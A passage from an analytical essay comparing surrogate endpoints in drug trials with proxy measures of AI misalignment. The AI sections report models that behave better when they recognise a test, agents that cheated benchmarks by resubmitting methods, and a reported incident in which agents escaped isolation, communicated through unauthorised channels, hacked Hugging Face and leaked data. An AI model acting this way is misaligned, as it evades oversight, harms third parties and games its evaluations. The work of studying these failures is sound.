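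Surrogates also make drugs look more effective. Ciani and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2013) compared 84 trials whose main endpoint was a surrogate with 101 whose main endpoint mattered directly to patients. On average, treatment cut the odds of a bad result by 49% in the surrogate trials (odds ratio 0.51) and by 24% in the others (0.76). The surrogate trials were about half as large, and small trials tend to exaggerate treatment effects, but adjusting for size and other features did not remove the difference. The surrogate results weren't necessarily false, but a 49% reduction in the odds of a bad surrogate result doesn't imply an equal reduction for the outcomes that matter to patients.

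Critics often cite a starker figure, that only 14% of cancer drugs approved on surrogates later proved to extend life. The prostate cancer article that sets out the German limits attributes this figure to a review, and Kim and Prasad's 2015 analysis of FDA approvals gives the same percentage, from 5 drugs out of 36. This does not mean that the other 86% failed, because 18 of the 36 drugs (50%) had failed to improve survival and 13 (36%) had no published survival result.

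### What waiting would have cost

Defenders of early approval can point to large gains. HIV drugs and imatinib, which transformed the treatment of chronic myeloid leukaemia, reached patients sooner because the FDA accepted surrogates. Merck says that its cancer drug pembrolizumab reached patients about three years earlier than it would have through regular approval. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022. That is an average of three and a half months per patient, although a few very good drugs probably account for much of the total.

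In rare diseases, a trial may not be feasible without a surrogate. There may be too few patients to detect a difference in deaths, and if the disease progresses slowly, a trial that measures survival may take decades. *Pivotal Studies for Drugs About to Be Launched for Rare Diseases* accepts that overall survival is a poor endpoint in such cases. But rarity also makes surrogates harder to validate. The article favours clinical endpoints other than survival, because researchers may not know how good a surrogate is when the trial begins. It also warns that researchers can mislabel outcomes as surrogates when those outcomes matter to patients in their own right.

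These gains are strong evidence for having an early approval route. They don't show that the FDA needs to accept weak surrogates or tolerate late confirmatory trials, because the best examples had large effects that later trials confirmed. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed 15 people from drug companies, insurers, patient groups and other organizations. The interviewees expected a drug to succeed if it had a large effect on the surrogate, but were pessimistic when a company turned to accelerated approval as a "salvage option" after failing to qualify for regular approval.

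### Amyloid in Alzheimer's disease

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE. Their main endpoint was a score of memory and daily functioning that runs from 0 to 18, with higher scores for worse dementia. The company stopped both trials in March 2019 because they seemed certain to fail. The drug had cleared much of the plaque in both. When the remaining data were included, patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined by 0.39 points less than those on placebo, but in ENGAGE the high dose made no difference.

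The FDA's outside advisers opposed approving the drug, but the agency approved it in June 2021 on the grounds that clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. Three of the advisers then resigned. The drug initially cost $56,000 a year. An investigation by two House committees raised the possibility that the FDA had used accelerated approval to get around clinical results that were too weak for regular approval.

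The strongest objection to the FDA's approval of aducanumab is that Biogen had already measured the true endpoint. A surrogate is useful when nobody has done that, but Biogen had done it in more than 3,000 people, with contradictory results that the amyloid scans did not help explain. The FDA also gave Biogen until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial, and the company abandoned the drug in January 2024 without finishing the trial.

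Later antibodies did better. Lecanemab received accelerated approval based on amyloid reduction in January 2023, after its confirmatory trial, Clarity AD, had finished. In that trial of 1,795 people, those on the drug declined by 1.21 points over 18 months, compared with 1.66 for those on placebo, and the FDA granted full approval in July 2023. Donanemab also slowed decline in a large trial, and it received regular approval in July 2024 without first going through accelerated approval.

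The judgement that clearing amyloid can help patients therefore looks better now than in 2021, but amyloid remains a poor guide to how much they benefit. The gain with lecanemab was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and doctors disagree about whether a family would notice it. In two trials, another antibody, gantenerumab, lowered amyloid without significantly slowing decline. Amyloid scans also don't detect the main side effect, brain swelling, which appeared on MRI in 12.6% of people on lecanemab and 1.7% on placebo.

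### Camizestrant and the starting point of the clock

In the dispute over the breast cancer drug camizestrant, nobody doubted the effect on the surrogate. The disagreement was about what it meant.

Many advanced breast cancers grow in response to oestrogen. Doctors usually treat them first with an aromatase inhibitor, which lowers oestrogen, and a second drug that stops cells dividing. In about 40% of patients, the tumour acquires mutations in ESR1, the gene for the oestrogen receptor, and no longer needs oestrogen to grow. Blood tests can detect these mutations in fragments of tumour DNA before a scan shows any growth. AstraZeneca proposed switching patients to camizestrant, a drug that blocks the receptor and breaks it down, as soon as a mutation appeared.

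The Los Angeles Times' *Camizestrant Approved on ESR1 Blood Test* gives the results of the drug company's trial, SERENA-6. Investigators tested 3,256 patients and randomised 315 who had an ESR1 mutation but no tumour growth on scans. Half switched to camizestrant and the rest stayed on their aromatase inhibitor. Median progression-free survival was 16.0 months for patients who switched and 9.2 months for those who did not (hazard ratio 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.60).

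FDA reviewers objected that doctors could instead wait until the cancer grows and switch to camizestrant then. The control group's 9.2 months cover only the time before that later switch. If the later switch had held the cancer back for about seven more months, waiting would have controlled it for roughly as long as switching early. SERENA-6 could not test this because control patients were not allowed camizestrant afterwards, and only 14% of them received another drug of its type.

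Two further results favour the drug but are inconclusive. The time until the cancer had also progressed on the next treatment was 25.7 months with camizestrant and 19.1 months without it, but most of the control group had still not received a drug of this type. The hazard ratio for death was 0.87, but only 30% of patients had died, and the confidence interval of 0.57 to 1.30 is compatible with a large benefit or a substantial harm. The FDA does not expect the final survival analysis until about 2028 and estimates its power at only 63%.

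On 30 April 2026 the advisory committee voted 6 to 3 that AstraZeneca had not shown a clinically meaningful benefit from camizestrant. Stanley Lipkowitz of the National Cancer Institute would have voted yes if the drug had improved survival, according to BioSpace's *AstraZeneca’s breast cancer pill hit with review delay after negative adcomm vote*. He shared the FDA's concern that other companies would copy the design. Fierce Biotech's *AstraZeneca's camizestrant ambitions stumble as FDA panel rejects novel oral SERD proposal* reports the company's reply that waiting lets tumours acquire more mutations and become harder to treat.

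Harpreet Singh, a former head of an FDA cancer division, thought the committee had focused too much on survival in a trial too small to measure it. She says in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* (McKenzie) that she would have voted yes, because a longer time without progression is valuable in itself. If she is right, progression-free survival is partly a true endpoint here. But her argument is weaker for a patient who feels well on either treatment and could take the same drug later.

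The FDA approved camizestrant on 4 September 2026, against the committee's advice, but gave it only accelerated approval. The FDA (2026) acknowledged that nobody has confirmed whether patients benefit from acting on the blood test rather than waiting for progression, and it required further studies. A trial that randomised patients to switch early or at progression would test this directly, but AstraZeneca's next large trial, SERENA-4, evaluates the drug as a first treatment. BioSpace's *AstraZeneca’s SERD pill overcomes adcomm defeat to win FDA nod* gave the second half of 2026 as the expected date for SERENA-4's results.

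The label also warns that camizestrant can disturb the heart's rhythm, sometimes fatally, when patients take it with certain other drugs. Progression-free survival counts any such death, but 315 patients are too few to measure how often a rare one occurs.

### Micro-dystrophin and RGX-202

The surrogate for RGX-202, REGENXBIO's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, may not predict benefit at all. Like Pfizer's failed therapy, RGX-202 makes muscles produce a shortened dystrophin, called micro-dystrophin. REGENXBIO (2026) announced in May that 28 of 30 boys had micro-dystrophin at 10% or more of the normal dystrophin level after 12 weeks, with an average of 71.1%.

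The company also had a year of motor function results for nine boys. The boys did better than a comparison group from outside the trial, and those with more of the protein improved more. The announcement gives the correlation as ".094", but the p-value of 0.0002 fits 0.94. With nine boys, a correlation of 0.94 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.99, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

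The correlation is still between patients who all received the therapy, and age could explain some of it. Boys over eight produced less of the protein, 41.6% on average. Untreated boys with Duchenne also tend to gain skills until about seven and lose them later. So younger boys would have more protein and better scores even if the protein did nothing. REGENXBIO partly allowed for this by comparing each boy with the course a statistical model predicted for him, and the correlation was still about 0.92. How much that helps depends on how well the model predicts the course of these nine boys, whose families and assessors knew they had been treated.

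The FDA recommended a randomised trial but told the company that a comparison with patients from outside the study might be enough if the effect was large. The PJ Media opinion piece *FDA Should Demand Proof, Not Just Protein, for Duchenne* (2026) defends that caution by citing the CIFFREO trial, in which boys with plenty of mini-dystrophin did no better than boys on placebo.

REGENXBIO's chief medical officer, Steve Pakola, argues that such proteins differ. In Fierce Biotech's *Regenxbio reaps pivotal win for Duchenne muscular dystrophy gene therapy*, he points out that RGX-202's version keeps the C-terminal domain, a part of dystrophin he considers important. He may be right, in which case CIFFREO counts for less against RGX-202. But if each version works differently, a good result with one doesn't validate the others either, so the evidence for RGX-202 has to come from its own nine boys.

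The company's complaint about consistency is fairer. In 2023 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Elevidys, a similar therapy from Sarepta, on the basis of micro-dystrophin. A placebo-controlled trial then missed its main endpoint for motor function, yet in 2024 the agency granted full approval for patients who could still walk. Sarepta also has two older drugs that make muscle cells produce some dystrophin. According to BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs*, their confirmatory trial found no significant improvement in motor function, but Sarepta has applied for full approval, citing data from ordinary medical practice. The FDA is due to decide by 28 February 2027. The agency's table still lists skeletal muscle dystrophin as a surrogate for drugs of that kind.

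Past leniency is a poor reason to be lenient again, particularly after patients have died following treatment with Elevidys. Randomised trials are also feasible. Solid Biosciences (2026) is running a placebo-controlled trial of a rival therapy while it discusses accelerated approval with the FDA. But a boy who waits three years for a result may lose the ability to walk in that time. BioSpace's *REGENXBIO bets on FDA flexibility with filing plans for Duchenne gene therapy* links REGENXBIO's optimism to the departure of two senior officials, after which the FDA reversed several strict decisions on rare diseases.

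There is no decision yet. In November 2026, REGENXBIO (2026) said it would apply for approval in the first quarter of 2027 and hoped to receive it in the second half of that year. It plans to start a randomised, placebo-controlled trial outside the United States in the first half of 2027.

### Questions to ask of a trial

In August 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on overall survival in cancer trials to make such disputes easier to judge. The agency asks companies to collect and analyse data on deaths in every randomised trial, even when the main endpoint is a surrogate, and to decide in advance how they would detect a harmful effect on survival. CAST's monitoring board took the same precaution when it set a boundary for harm.

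Two sets of reporting rules published in 2024, SPIRIT-Surrogate for trial protocols and CONSORT-Surrogate for trial reports, require investigators to state that an endpoint is a surrogate and to justify using it. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* reprints two examples. In one, the investigators support the use of systolic blood pressure with a meta-analysis of 123 trials and 613,815 participants. In the other, which tested a drug that lowers parathyroid hormone, they acknowledge that no published data document a clinical benefit from the 30% fall they used as the endpoint, and they cite only observational studies. Both reports meet the standard, which requires investigators to disclose their evidence but leaves readers to decide whether it is good enough.

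The first four questions below follow the reporting rules, and the disputes over amyloid, camizestrant and RGX-202 suggest the rest.

1. Do the investigators call the endpoint a surrogate and name the outcome it stands for?
2. Why did they not measure that outcome? A rare disease or a wait of decades is a better reason than a saving of a few months.
3. How many randomised trials have compared effects on the surrogate with effects on the outcome, and how widely did the results scatter? A correlation between patients does not answer this.
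4. Did those trials test treatments that work in the same way, in similar patients?
5. Is the effect on the surrogate big enough to predict a benefit after allowing for that scatter?
6. Has anyone already measured the true endpoint for this drug? If so, those results should count for more than the surrogate.
7. Did the comparison group receive what patients would otherwise get, including the same drug at a later stage?
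8. How many deaths or other serious harms could the trial have missed?
9. Who will measure the true endpoint, by what date, and who can withdraw the drug if the result is bad?

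## What experiments show about proxy measures of misalignment

In alignment research, the treatment is a change in how developers train a model, or another mitigation such as a filter. The surrogate is the measure researchers use to judge the treatment, such as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks), an auditor's rating of the model's conversations, or the rate of bad behaviour in staged tasks. The true endpoint is how the model behaves in real use. If developers plan to use the same method on later, more capable models, the true endpoint also includes how those models behave.

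Unlike doctors, alignment researchers can copy a model, train one copy with the mitigation and one without, and give both the same task. Chance still affects training, so they need to train several copies each way.

Their disadvantage is that they rarely observe the true endpoint. Companies collect data on how people use their products, but *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that clicks, retention and completed tasks measure whether a system meets the company's goals, and do not validate benchmark-based claims of alignment. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), one person who builds safety benchmarks explained that it is generally unclear what a good or bad score means, and another worried that scores could give developers a false sense of safety.

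Most experiments therefore compare one proxy with another that should be closer to real use, much as the myeloma researchers compared residual disease with progression-free survival. There is reason to doubt the first proxy if it improves and the closer one doesn't, but even when both improve, researchers still need evidence that the improvement carries over to real use.

### When a model recognises the test

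Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, used it to discourage covert actions, such as hiding information from the people a model works for. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that covert actions became less common in staged tasks. The trained models also showed more evaluation awareness, meaning they recognised more often that they were being tested.

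An invented example shows why the second result complicates the first. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of tasks it doesn't recognise as tests and 1% of those it does. Before training, it recognises 20% of the tests, so its measured rate of covert action is 8.2%. After training, it recognises 80%, and the measured rate falls by about two-thirds, to 2.8%. But in real use, where nothing looks like a test, the model still acts covertly 10% of the time. If training had also halved the rate in unrecognised tests to 5%, the measured rate would have fallen by 78%, to 1.8%, while the rate in real use would have fallen by 50%.

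To test how much of the improvement came from models recognising the tests, the researchers changed the models' awareness of being tested. Misbehaviour rose when they removed this awareness, so it probably explained some of the improvement. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar finding by Anthropic.

This is better evidence than researchers would get by keeping only the responses in which a model does not mention a test. Training changes which tasks make the model suspect a test, so the responses kept after training would come from different tasks than those kept before it. Doctors make the same mistake when they compare treated and untreated patients who ended up with the same marker level.

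Evaluation awareness does not distort every measure. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models favour their own survival, then suppressed evaluation awareness in two models by altering their internal activity. Measured self-preservation did not rise in either. The paper reports an ambiguous result for a third model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, which voiced awareness in 42.6% of cases and had a low self-preservation score of 12.7%. It may have had little self-preservation bias, or it may have suppressed the behaviour because it recognised the test.

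Researchers also struggle to measure models' awareness of being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses two measures: how often a model mentions a test without prompting, and how well it can tell test records from records of real use when asked. A model could do well on the second and never mention a test, so a low count on the first does not rule out awareness.

Researchers also cannot remove evaluation awareness just by telling a model that it is deployed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model whose output contains a marker that depends strongly on whether the prompt looks like an evaluation. The marker almost disappeared when the instructions said that the task was not an evaluation. Saying that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also test a deployed model.

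Baek and colleagues found something similar when they asked models to classify conversations as tests or real use. Even with instructions that described a real deployment, models chose "test" 15% to 55% of the time. Text in the style of an AI researcher, with technical vocabulary and citations, raised the figure by 13 to 27 percentage points. The question may itself have suggested a test, so these percentages probably exaggerate how often models would classify a conversation as a test without being asked. The question is less likely to explain the effect of writing style, because it was the same for both styles.

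Baek and colleagues think that some models misbehave in tests because they are trying to please researchers who hope to find something interesting. If so, a test could overstate misalignment, and a mitigation that only made a model less eager to please could improve its score without changing its behavior in real use. They looked inside one model for activity related to pleasing evaluators and to scheming, but found that current methods could not distinguish the two explanations.

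*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

### Safety training that fixes familiar questions

A measure can also mislead because the test covers too few situations, even when the model doesn't know it is being tested. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on its training tasks. Models that learned to cheat also became misaligned more broadly. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard form of safety training that rewards answers people prefer. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), the model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks, where it uses tools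 and takes many steps.

Standard safety training usually compares two short answers to one short prompt, so chat tests closely resemble it. An agent reads longer and more varied inputs, acts on other systems and reacts to the results. *Questionnaire Responses* also cites work in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out when acting as agents. It calls this evidence preliminary, since nobody knows how large the gap between chat and agent behavior usually is or how it changes with more training.

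Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) measured such a gap directly in *Conditional misalignment*. They built on an earlier finding, called emergent misalignment, that models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also gave malicious or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Several mitigations seemed to fix this. Dubiński and colleagues applied them and asked the models the eight standard questions used to detect the problem, first in their ordinary form and then with wording or formatting that resembled the training data. For the code-trained models in the first five rows below, the second version added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

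| Model and training | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code, 10% benign chat | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code, 10% benign chat | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | near zero | 0.41% |
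| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

All these models appear nearly free of misalignment on the standard questions, but with the cue, their rates of misaligned answers differ by a factor of about 100. A developer therefore could not have used the standard score to choose a mitigation. Adding benign chat to the training data mostly hid the misalignment, while training on benign examples afterwards removed nearly all of it, even with the cue.

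The cue is plausible, since people often ask models for answers in a code format. But the experiments were small and artificial. Few developers would train a model on data that was 90% insecure code, and the researchers chose the cues knowing what the training data contained. A developer who did not know which examples had caused the problem would have to guess which cues to test.

One mitigation, inoculation prompting, created a new trigger for the behaviour it was meant to prevent. It adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so that the model does not learn to behave that way in general. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on training data that leads GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question uses a particular format. Without inoculation, the models gave his name as their own in 31% of answers. After inoculation, most of the models almost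 never did so under ordinary conditions, but they did so nearly 100% of the time when the inoculation instruction appeared again. Some unrelated instructions that shared a few words with it also triggered the persona. Results varied greatly between training runs. Under one of these unrelated instructions, some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so in 90% of answers.

Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production models. That training differs from the experiments in ways that seem to help. It probably uses the model's own outputs, and when Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own outputs, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the original instruction, compared with 21.6% when the training answers came from a different model. Milder or opposite instructions no longer triggered any misalignment. But training on the model's own outputs did not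 help every model they tried.

Two papers tested whether benchmark scores identify the models most prone to misalignment. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared seven safety benchmarks with the misalignment that models developed during reinforcement learning, and most of the benchmarks failed to predict it. The exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which was predictive only where models could cheat by guessing what the user wanted. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that scores on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, had an association of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) but only 0.13 with a measure of misalignment. Some of the 0.72 association is to be expected, because the jailbreak test also measures compliance with harmful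 requests.

These are correlations between models, so even a high one would not establish that a mitigation which raises the score also improves conduct.

### Mitigations found by automated researchers

To see whether effects on one measure predict effects on another, researchers need many mitigations tested on both. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) produced an unusually large set in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again. They submitted 1,601 methods.

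For each kind of behaviour, the agents worked to improve three to five benchmark scores. Chen and colleagues measured success on each benchmark by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 on a scale ending at 1 would close half the gap to the maximum. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. This favors methods that work on every benchmark. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 43%, whereas its ordinary average would be 63%. A method that failed to improve one of them would score zero.

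The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Those figures are somewhat too high, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. Chen and colleagues found 39 attempts at cheating, 26 of which exploited this noise by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

Other measures also improved, which matters more for validation. Each kind of behaviour had a further benchmark that the agents never saw, and their top-ranked method improved the model's score on it in all ten cases. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour over several turns and a judge rates the worst of it from 1 to 10. The selected methods lowered these ratings for almost every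 kind of behaviour.

How well gains carried over to other benchmarks depended heavily on how many benchmarks a team had to improve. One team of agents tried to protect a model against prompt injection, in which text that the model processes contains hidden instructions. With only one benchmark to improve, the team closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different single benchmark, also made large gains, almost none of which carried over.

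For two of the ten behaviours, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different points in the ranking, with 100 audits each. A lower audit rating is better.

| Method's rank on the benchmarks | Deception, audit rating | Prompt injection, audit rating |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the 50th percentile | 5.4 | 2.5 |
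| Best method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

All the methods in the table improved the benchmarks, but the lowest-ranked method for deception made the audit rating significantly worse. A small gain on these benchmarks was not enough to predict a gain in the audit. The surrogate threshold effect addresses the same problem in drug trials. Above the middle of the ranking, further gains on the benchmarks brought little or no improvement in the audit. Four methods for each behaviour are too few to show whether the benefit levels off or just grows more slowly. The small models may also have had little room left to improve.

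The agents could also raise some scores by making a model less useful. In a longer experiment, they worked on ten behaviours at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests more often. Without this rule, a method that scored 48.0 would have won, while the best accepted method scored 21.6. The main experiments included a check on general ability, but like a drug trial too small to detect extra deaths, it could miss any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

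In the longer experiment, Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that increased signs of evaluation awareness. The judge looked for these signs in the conversation, so a model that recognised the audit without saying so would have passed. Training that penalises whatever a monitor flags can remove the signs of a behaviour while the behaviour continues.

This is good evidence that improvement on several varied benchmarks predicts improvement on a new test of the same behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about real use, because the audits targeted the same kinds of behaviour as the benchmarks and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as both auditor and judge. Chen and colleagues describe all these evaluations as proxies, and they did not test whether the gains would persist after extensive further training on other tasks. They first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably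 Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title is narrower.

Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its ratings on the Petri audit. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap in Petri scores, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is the most ambitious result, but it needs the most caution because Petri was both the training target and the measure of success. The two versions of Opus 4.8 may still differ in ways that the audit does not cover.

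*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leaving developers falsely confident. Chen and colleagues reduced that danger by using fixed benchmarks to judge what worked. However, if a benchmark is flawed, agents that test more than a hundred methods against it are more likely than a human researcher to find a method that exploits the flaw.

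### The Hugging Face incident

None of these studies followed a mitigation into real use, so the closest thing to outcome data comes from incidents. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to isolate them, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, all without being told to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model it calls Internal Model 1. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

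A developer's pre-release assessment should predict conduct like this, but it is hard to check whether one did for either model. OpenAI did not intend to release Internal Model 1, so the public had no release assessment to compare with its conduct. GPT-5.6 Sol was running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have, so a favourable assessment of the public version could have been correct and still been of little use to OpenAI in judging the risk of running the model internally. Assessments that cover only released products therefore miss some important conduct.

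The incident is more informative about monitoring, which OpenAI could have used as a continuous measure of misconduct. An agent left the first unauthorised message on 12 May. Later that month, an internal team noticed such activity and disallowed internet access. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI uncovered the agents' activity and connected it to the attack only after an alert on 19 July.

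OpenAI then used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitors and ran them over old training records. It found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. Anyone who had judged the model by what staff understood in June would have underestimated the problem. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report, the company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

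The agents also knew that they were in an evaluation. Many had already found the answer they needed by cheating, but they continued the attack because they believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained it. They were wrong, and the extra effort gained them nothing. Awareness of a test made models behave better in the Apollo Research and OpenAI study, but here the agents' beliefs about scoring helped to make them behave worse, perhaps because they thought they were in a test of skill, where success mattered, rather than a test of conduct.

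Independent evidence about the incident is limited. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The behaviour developed over weeks outside that period, and most of what outsiders know about those weeks comes from OpenAI.

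### What a few incidents can prove

A single incident can refute a measure if the measure implied that such an incident was very unlikely. Suppose testers estimate that a model takes a serious unauthorised action once in a million tasks. If they are right, the chance of even one such action in 10,000 tasks is about 1%. One confirmed case would therefore be strong evidence that the tests had understated the risk, provided the tests were meant to cover those conditions. No control group is necessary, because the prediction was about the rate itself.

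An absence of incidents is much weaker evidence for a measure. If the model completes 10,000 tasks without a serious unauthorised action, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate still extends to about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the predicted rate. If monitoring catches only half of such actions, the upper limit doubles to 6 in 10,000. The calculation also holds only if tasks are independent. In the Hugging Face incident, agents shared discoveries and took up one another's goals, so one agent's misconduct made misconduct by others more likely. Thousands of uneventful tasks could all predate the first such discovery.

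Even a precisely known incident rate would not show that a mitigation had worked. Researchers would also need to know how the same model would have behaved without it, just as CAST's investigators needed a placebo group to attribute deaths to the drugs. Companies release different models with different safeguards to different users, so if a newer model causes fewer incidents, the mitigation may be responsible, but so may a better filter or easier tasks. Nor does an incident prove that a mitigation was useless, since the model might have behaved worse without it.

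### Models that never reach users

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in use. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Because OpenAI withheld the model, nobody can compare those results with its behaviour in public use.

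Companies that release only the models that pass a safety test don't learn how the others would have behaved after release. Suppose 100 models take the test, 60 pass, and 6 of those 60 later cause serious harm. If 20 of the 40 that failed would also have caused harm, the test separated safer models from more dangerous ones. If only 4 would have caused harm, the rate is 10% in both groups, so the test was worthless and kept 36 harmless models from users. The records of released models would be the same in both cases. Doctors would have been similarly uninformed about interferon-gamma if its investigators had stopped at the laboratory measurements.

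Despite this uncertainty, OpenAI may still have been right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their authorised tasks and broken into another company's systems, so a test of whether a model stays within its limits measures something close to the true endpoint. A false alarm would deprive users of a useful model for a time, while a missed danger could harm people who never agreed to use it.

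## How to validate a proxy measure of misalignment

To validate a surrogate, doctors need many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the clinical outcome. AI developers can produce the equivalent themselves by applying many mitigations, each to a separate copy of a model, and measuring both the proxy and an outcome closer to real use on each copy.

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, worked out this approach for commercial products in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026). The paper is about when a company can release a change to a product built on a language model because a test score improved, without first trying the change on users. Building on Daniels and Hughes and on Buyse and colleagues, Schultzberg treats each change as a trial and examines whether effects on the score predict effects on users.

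No published study appears to have validated a measure of misalignment this way, although some AI researchers have begun to cite the medical literature. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) and *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (2026) both cite Prentice, and the first also cites Fleming and DeMets.

### Name the true endpoint

"Misalignment" is too vague to be an endpoint. A definition has to state which behaviour counts, in which system, over what period, and who judges it. For a company's coding agents, the endpoint might be the share of internal tasks over six months in which an agent does something nobody authorised, as judged by people who read a random sample of the records. The sample is random because people who read only the records an automatic monitor flagged would miss whatever the monitor missed.

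*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* proposes that every claim about alignment should state whether researchers collected the evidence at the level of the model, a response, an interaction or deployment. None of the 16 benchmarks it examined tested whether a system helps users check its output. A developer who cares about that outcome would have to build a new measure.

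Serious misbehaviour may be too rare to measure directly every time a mitigation is tested. Suppose agents take an unauthorised action in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and a mitigation halves that rate. By the formula for comparing two death rates, detecting the change takes about 47,000 tasks with the mitigation and as many without it. Running the tasks may be affordable, but having people judge them all probably is not.

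Developers need a held-out outcome that is closer to real use than the proxy but still practical to measure for every mitigation. It might be the rate of unauthorised actions in long, realistic tasks that people have checked. Nobody should use it to design, train or choose the mitigations. It is still a surrogate, as progression-free survival was in the myeloma analysis, so a good result validates the proxy only as a predictor of the held-out outcome.

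### Check the measure across models

Researchers should first confirm that the proxy measures the behaviour it is supposed to measure. In the study of automated researchers, Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it, to check that the labels were correct and that the model was misbehaving rather than misunderstanding the task. They also required benchmarks for the same behaviour to differ in subject, data, scoring or form of interaction, to avoid measuring one thing several times. A sample of 25 reliably reveals only common faults. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the sample would contain no errors 28% of the time.

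The next check is whether models with better scores also do better on the held-out outcome. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios where behaving well had a downside, such as the risk of embarrassment from an honest answer. Models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on others. In a statistical analysis, a single "general alignment factor" accounted for much of the variation, similar to the general factor in research on human intelligence.

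Most measures of good conduct may rise and fall together across models, for example because one developer took more care than another over every part of training. Almost any of these measures would then correlate with the held-out outcome, so the correlation alone is not enough to validate one as a surrogate.

The correlation will also be imprecise. With 24 models, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.86. The true uncertainty is greater, because models from the same developer share data and training methods.

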